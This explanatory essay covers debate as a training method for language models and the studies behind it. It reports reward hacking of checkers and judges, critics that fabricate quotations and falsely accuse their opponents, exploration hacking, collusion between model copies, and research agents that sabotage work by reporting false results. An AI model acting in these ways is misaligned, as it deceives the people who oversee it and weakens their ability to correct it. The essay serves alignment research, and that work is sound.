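When debate is used for training, the verdicts serve only as rewards for improving the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a Google DeepMind team, says that only the proposer's first answer is used after training. Users see no critique or verdict, so the developer runs the critic's search only during training, not for every question users ask. Suppose critics make 100 attempts on each of a million training answers, and the finished model then answers a billion questions. That is one attempt for every ten questions. Making 100 attempts on every user question would take 1,000 times as many.

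Search budgets can be far larger in training than in everyday use. A larger budget increases the reward for right answers, but it also strengthens the proposer's incentive to learn whichever lies the search still misses.

### How much being right pays

Suppose an accepted answer earns the proposer 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The judge accepts a right answer with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability 1 − f, so being right is worth

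(1 − e) − (1 − f) = f − e.

A proposer that is right with probability P gets an average reward of 1 − f + P(f − e). If it is right 10 percentage points more often, its average reward rises by 0.1 × (f − e).

In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, extra compute for every critic raised f from 50% to 80% and e from 5% to 12%. This barely changed the number of correct verdicts, but it raised the reward for being right by half.

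| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 860 | 864 |
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Reward for being right (f − e) | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The proposer's incentive on a single question, unlike the number of correct verdicts, does not depend on how many answers are right to begin with. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the extra search would make the verdicts worse overall, but it would still raise the reward for being right from 0.45 to 0.68. Giving every critic more compute is therefore easier to justify in training than when someone acts on the verdicts.

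Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found that the same quantity, f − e, governs learning from an unreliable checker. They call it J and define it as the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. They modelled GRPO, a common training algorithm that has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In their analysis, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative, while the model drifts if J is zero. As long as J stays positive, random errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. When the team trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

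A 50% larger gap does not make learning 50% faster, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In Rad and colleagues' model, the speed at a given level of accuracy is proportional to

J/√(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all answers that the checker accepts. If the proposer gets a question wrong 20% of the time, the extra search in the example raises this figure from 1.30 to 1.56, or by about a fifth. When the proposer is almost always right, the increase is only about 1%, because by then nearly all the variation in rewards comes from false rejections. Extra search for the critic therefore speeds up learning most on questions that the proposer often gets wrong.

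For training, accepting wrong answers also seems to be worse than rejecting right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, compares two of Rad and colleagues' runs with the same J of 0.3. The model reached an accuracy of 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with a clean checker. The difference is small, but it favours a critic that catches more lies even if it also raises some unfair objections.

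### Lies that survive the search

Training can work well despite random errors in the rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on programming problems and, with a fixed probability, inverted every test result for a group of answers. At error rates of up to 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of training with clean rewards, although the uncertainty was larger than one point. At 40%, the score fell substantially. The team drew new errors each time a question was repeated, so the errors tended to cancel out over later rounds.

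If a flaw is beyond a critic's ability, the critic will miss it every time the proposer repeats the answer, so these misses do not cancel out. Suppose one false answer in 50 has a flaw that the critic never finds. The chance that 100 false answers include at least one of these is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Even small training runs produce far more than 100 answers. One experiment with arithmetic problems, described below, generated 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. The proposer can produce an answer with one of these flaws by accident, without planning a deception or knowing that the critic will miss the flaw. If it wins, the training update makes similar answers more likely.

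The damage this does depends on how often the proposer can find the right answer instead. Suppose the critic catches all false answers except those with hidden flaws, which the judge treats just like right answers. If half of the proposer's attempts at a question are right, about 2% of the surviving answers have hidden flaws. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, about 95% do. The selection of hidden lies is therefore worst on the hardest questions, where people most need help checking answers.

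It also means a detection rate measured before training can be far too optimistic. In the earlier example of two equally common kinds of false claim, with hit rates of 10% and 0.001%, a critic with 100 attempts refutes about half of all false claims. If training moves the proposer to making only the hard kind, the same critic refutes only 0.1% of its false claims, and 1,000 attempts would raise this to just 1%. The judge might still reject some wrong answers because of false objections, but it would reject right answers for the same reason, so f − e would shrink towards zero.

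There is some evidence that detection gets worse as proposers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but every game's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Neither result comes from tracking a single proposer through debate training.

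### When a proposer can exploit a blind spot

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted blind spots in a checker to see which ones models would learn to exploit during training. The models added and subtracted long decimal numbers. The checker had the right answers but also accepted any response containing a certain word.

With a clean checker, one model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the secret word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did the sums, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", it learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

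Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-word triggers and found that the effect depended on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers caused a collapse. Rare phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers faded because right answers earned rewards more often. Rare phrases that appeared mostly in right answers could spread along with those answers and hold accuracy down.

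The checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true value. Accepting only close answers on one side of the true value halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but training went worse because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate, depending on which side was accepted. A developer who compared the two checkers by measuring f − e at the start would have preferred the one-sided checker, even though it did more harm.

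A flaw that works on only one question is harder to exploit than one that works on many. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 programming tasks using either about three original tests per task or about 105 additional ones. The weaker, original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, which inflated rewards by 8.37 percentage points in the main experiment. But on new tasks, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the model trained with the additional tests.

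An audit of all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs found that almost half had real bugs. The rest failed the additional tests for other reasons, such as quirks in the tests themselves. But the share of buggy programs did not grow during training, and the models had written the same wrong programs before it. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching a general way to cheat. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps on short programs, so a stronger model trained for longer might still learn a general way to cheat.

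A blind spot is most dangerous when the same trick works on many questions, which may be truer of persuasive tricks than of mathematical errors. When Google DeepMind's team trained on only a fifth of its data, models rewarded for true answers overfitted badly, while the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily. The researchers suggest that an AI judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. The ability to make obfuscated arguments could carry over in the same way, because the same method works on almost any subject.

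Hiding the critic's or judge's workings would not prevent a model from discovering their errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which covers methods for finding errors in checkers before training starts, assumes that a model can discover them through repeated rewards alone, without access to the checker's code.

Occasional reliable checks can help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When training had levelled off too early, using the perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to repair most of the damage. When accuracy had collapsed, they needed it at every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Debate on open questions has no perfect checker, but a very deep search on a sample of answers could do a similar job for flaws that are rare but possible to find.

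### Turning costly search into a better critic

The planted blind spots stayed fixed throughout training, but a critic can learn from successful searches. Suppose a developer runs a long search on each of many false claims, confirms the refutations with a tool, and trains the critic on the attempts that succeeded. If this raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds on similar claims from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success falls from 299 to 29. Searching 10,000 training claims with 300 attempts each takes three million attempts. Each later claim needs 270 fewer attempts, so the critic makes up for those three million after about 11,000 claims, not counting the compute used to train it.

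The large budget matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. With a hit rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts includes a success only 8% of the time, while a group of 300 does so 95% of the time. Larger groups therefore let the critic learn from flaws that ordinary training would almost never reward it for finding. More search can't help if the hit rate is zero. In Rad and colleagues' model, training only changes the probability of solutions that the AI already has some chance of producing.

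The first successful attempt to train language models for debate already used a small search to generate training data. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of reading task as Khan and colleagues. At each of the trained debater's turns, they sampled two speeches and continued the debate from each. They estimated each speech's value from the judge's confidence at the end of the debates that followed it, and trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate. Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 such comparisons.

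The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were right. Training a single AI to argue unopposed produced no such gain. The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much text, and what they learned worked about as well on a different judge.

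But the debaters showed little sign of having learned to refute each other. Judges did just as well with one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, and almost as well when they read two speeches written without knowledge of the opponent (75% accuracy, against 77% for debate). The benefit seems to have come from seeing good evidence for both sides. The experiment shows that search over speeches can improve a debater, but not that it can teach a critic to find hidden flaws.

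What the critic learns also depends on which successes the developer rewards. The critic should get better at finding bugs if it is rewarded for failing inputs that a computer has confirmed, but it may learn to mislead if it is rewarded for whatever convinced the judge.

### Long private reasoning and short public criticism

Google DeepMind's study, published in August 2026, shows how a developer can let the critic search while limiting its power over the judge. The team trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family as both proposer and critic on problems like those in a difficult American school competition. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. It voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

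Both debaters could reason privately at any length, but the critique shown to the judge had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

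With the limit, the proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge assessed answers without a critic. A model rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. That figure is rough because it is based on only one run with true answers, three without a critic and four with a critic.

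The larger difference came after the peak, when accuracy held up with debate but fell without it. Nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked on questions without known answers, so a developer training without a critic would not know when to stop.

Without a critic to oppose it, the proposer began inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. It did not develop this habit when a critic was present, but it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

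Private reasoning suits search because the critic can try many objections and discard those that fail before the judge sees anything. A failing input or a single wrong line fits easily within a 50-word limit, but the limit leaves less room to explain a flaw that emerges only from comparing several distant steps. The researchers acknowledge that it may keep critics from explaining subtle errors, and they consider finding a less restrictive rule an essential next step.

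The limit did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded when an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, even in runs where it was told to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. Letting the proposer rebut the critique then raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

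Rewards outweighed instructions for the proposer too. When the team told it to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower, but it eventually learned to solve the problems about as well as before. This is encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal a model has learned.

The researchers compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt, and they care only about the proposer's first answer. But both roles share the same weights, so the deployed model has also practised fabricating quotations. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. The researchers leave the effects of debate training on deception in general to future work.

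Training the critic may matter more than giving it extra search. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment likewise found that making an untrained critic more selective barely changed the proposer's accuracy. In the main runs, matches between earlier and later versions suggest that the critic stopped improving after about a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%. Google DeepMind's team does not know why accuracy levelled off below what true rewards achieved. Costly search might raise it further by finding better refutations, but nobody has tested this yet.

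### Better proposals alongside worse criticism

A critic can mislead the judge more and more often while the proposer keeps improving. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, discusses a July 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which this happened. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of their game, the critic attacked the proposal, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word.

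The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended higher than when the proposer faced the judge alone, though lower than with true rewards. But after about 50 steps, the judge began to reject far more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer at first and turn against it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer respond.

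The incentive f − e helps explain how both things can happen at once. If a judge rejects 90% of wrong answers (f) and 60% of right ones (e), its verdicts are very unfair to an honest proposer, but being right still raises the chance of winning from 10% to 40%. Training compares answers with each other, so a proposer that loses most of its debates can still learn which answers lose less often. If the critic's attacks became so effective that the judge rejected everything, f and e would both be 100% and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

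Google DeepMind's researchers think the two studies differ partly because Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit may also have made things worse, since a critic with so little space to look for real flaws has more to gain from strong language. The results came from a single run of each setup, so the exact pattern may not repeat.

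Exploitation of the judge remains an unsolved problem even with longer reasoning and word limits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls debate a promising training protocol but lists preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

### A protocol whose players did not learn

The theorem behind prover-estimator debate leaves finding a suitable critic to training. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train one in *When Debate Fails*.

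Both players started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and debated questions about long stories. Larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims. After every round of debates, the team trained the critic to bring its probabilities closer to those judgements. The team updated the proposer every fifth round, and training ran for up to 100 rounds.

Neither player improved much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and nearly all the critic's probabilities were close to 50%. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better in 120 rounds, which took four days.

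Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not translate into something this kind of training can learn, and they argue that scale is not the only reason. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a well-designed reward is of little use if the sub-claims are incoherent and the judgements are noisy. The proposer's behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a proposer would do once it responded to the incentives. The debates were also short, and none tested obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou suggest improving the sub-claims and judgements first, then training the critic to give accurate probabilities before it faces a proposer that learns.

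### What a safety case would require of training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

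1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do noticeably better by adopting a different strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The setting is one in which a small number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Computation matters most for the first claim, which requires that honest play be the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits and that training be able to find it. For prover-estimator debate, Buhl and colleagues require that the critic need at most polynomially more compute than the proposer. They want a proof that such a pair of debaters exists, and evidence that training has converged and has not converged on a poor strategy.

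They think there is only weak evidence that training will find an equilibrium just because one exists. Efficient methods can find the equilibria of simple games whose strategies can all be listed in a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game. Honest play might also be infeasible when a model knows something that it cannot practically defend step by step.

Another obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might hold back a good counterargument. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and two copies of a misaligned model could agree to fool the judge. Google DeepMind's team accepts this limit and proposes to start debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

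Extra search could help test whether training has finished. Buhl and colleagues suggest drawing many samples from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate how much more reward a debater could gain by exploring further. They also suggest freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the critic hasn't missed any easily found attacks. If it drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the original training had not finished. But a lie that no critic can find passes both tests, so the sketch also needs a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments.

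The second claim depends on the kind of errors the judges make. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, as largely happened in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. They therefore worry about systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that even a rare systematic error can be serious if the proposer already produces the behaviour that triggers it.

The third claim extends the search beyond training. Google DeepMind's plan drops the critic after training, but in the safety case every answer and action also goes through a debate during use, and the developer retrains the model at regular intervals. A finished research paper has to win several debates in a row. If the debates are independent and each wrongly rejects sound work 12% of the time, as in the example with extra compute for critics, a sound paper has only a 28% chance of passing ten. Repeating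 debates also wouldn't catch flaws that critics never find.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. They see the lack of a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking as a major gap, and expect that closing it will require new methods for examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.
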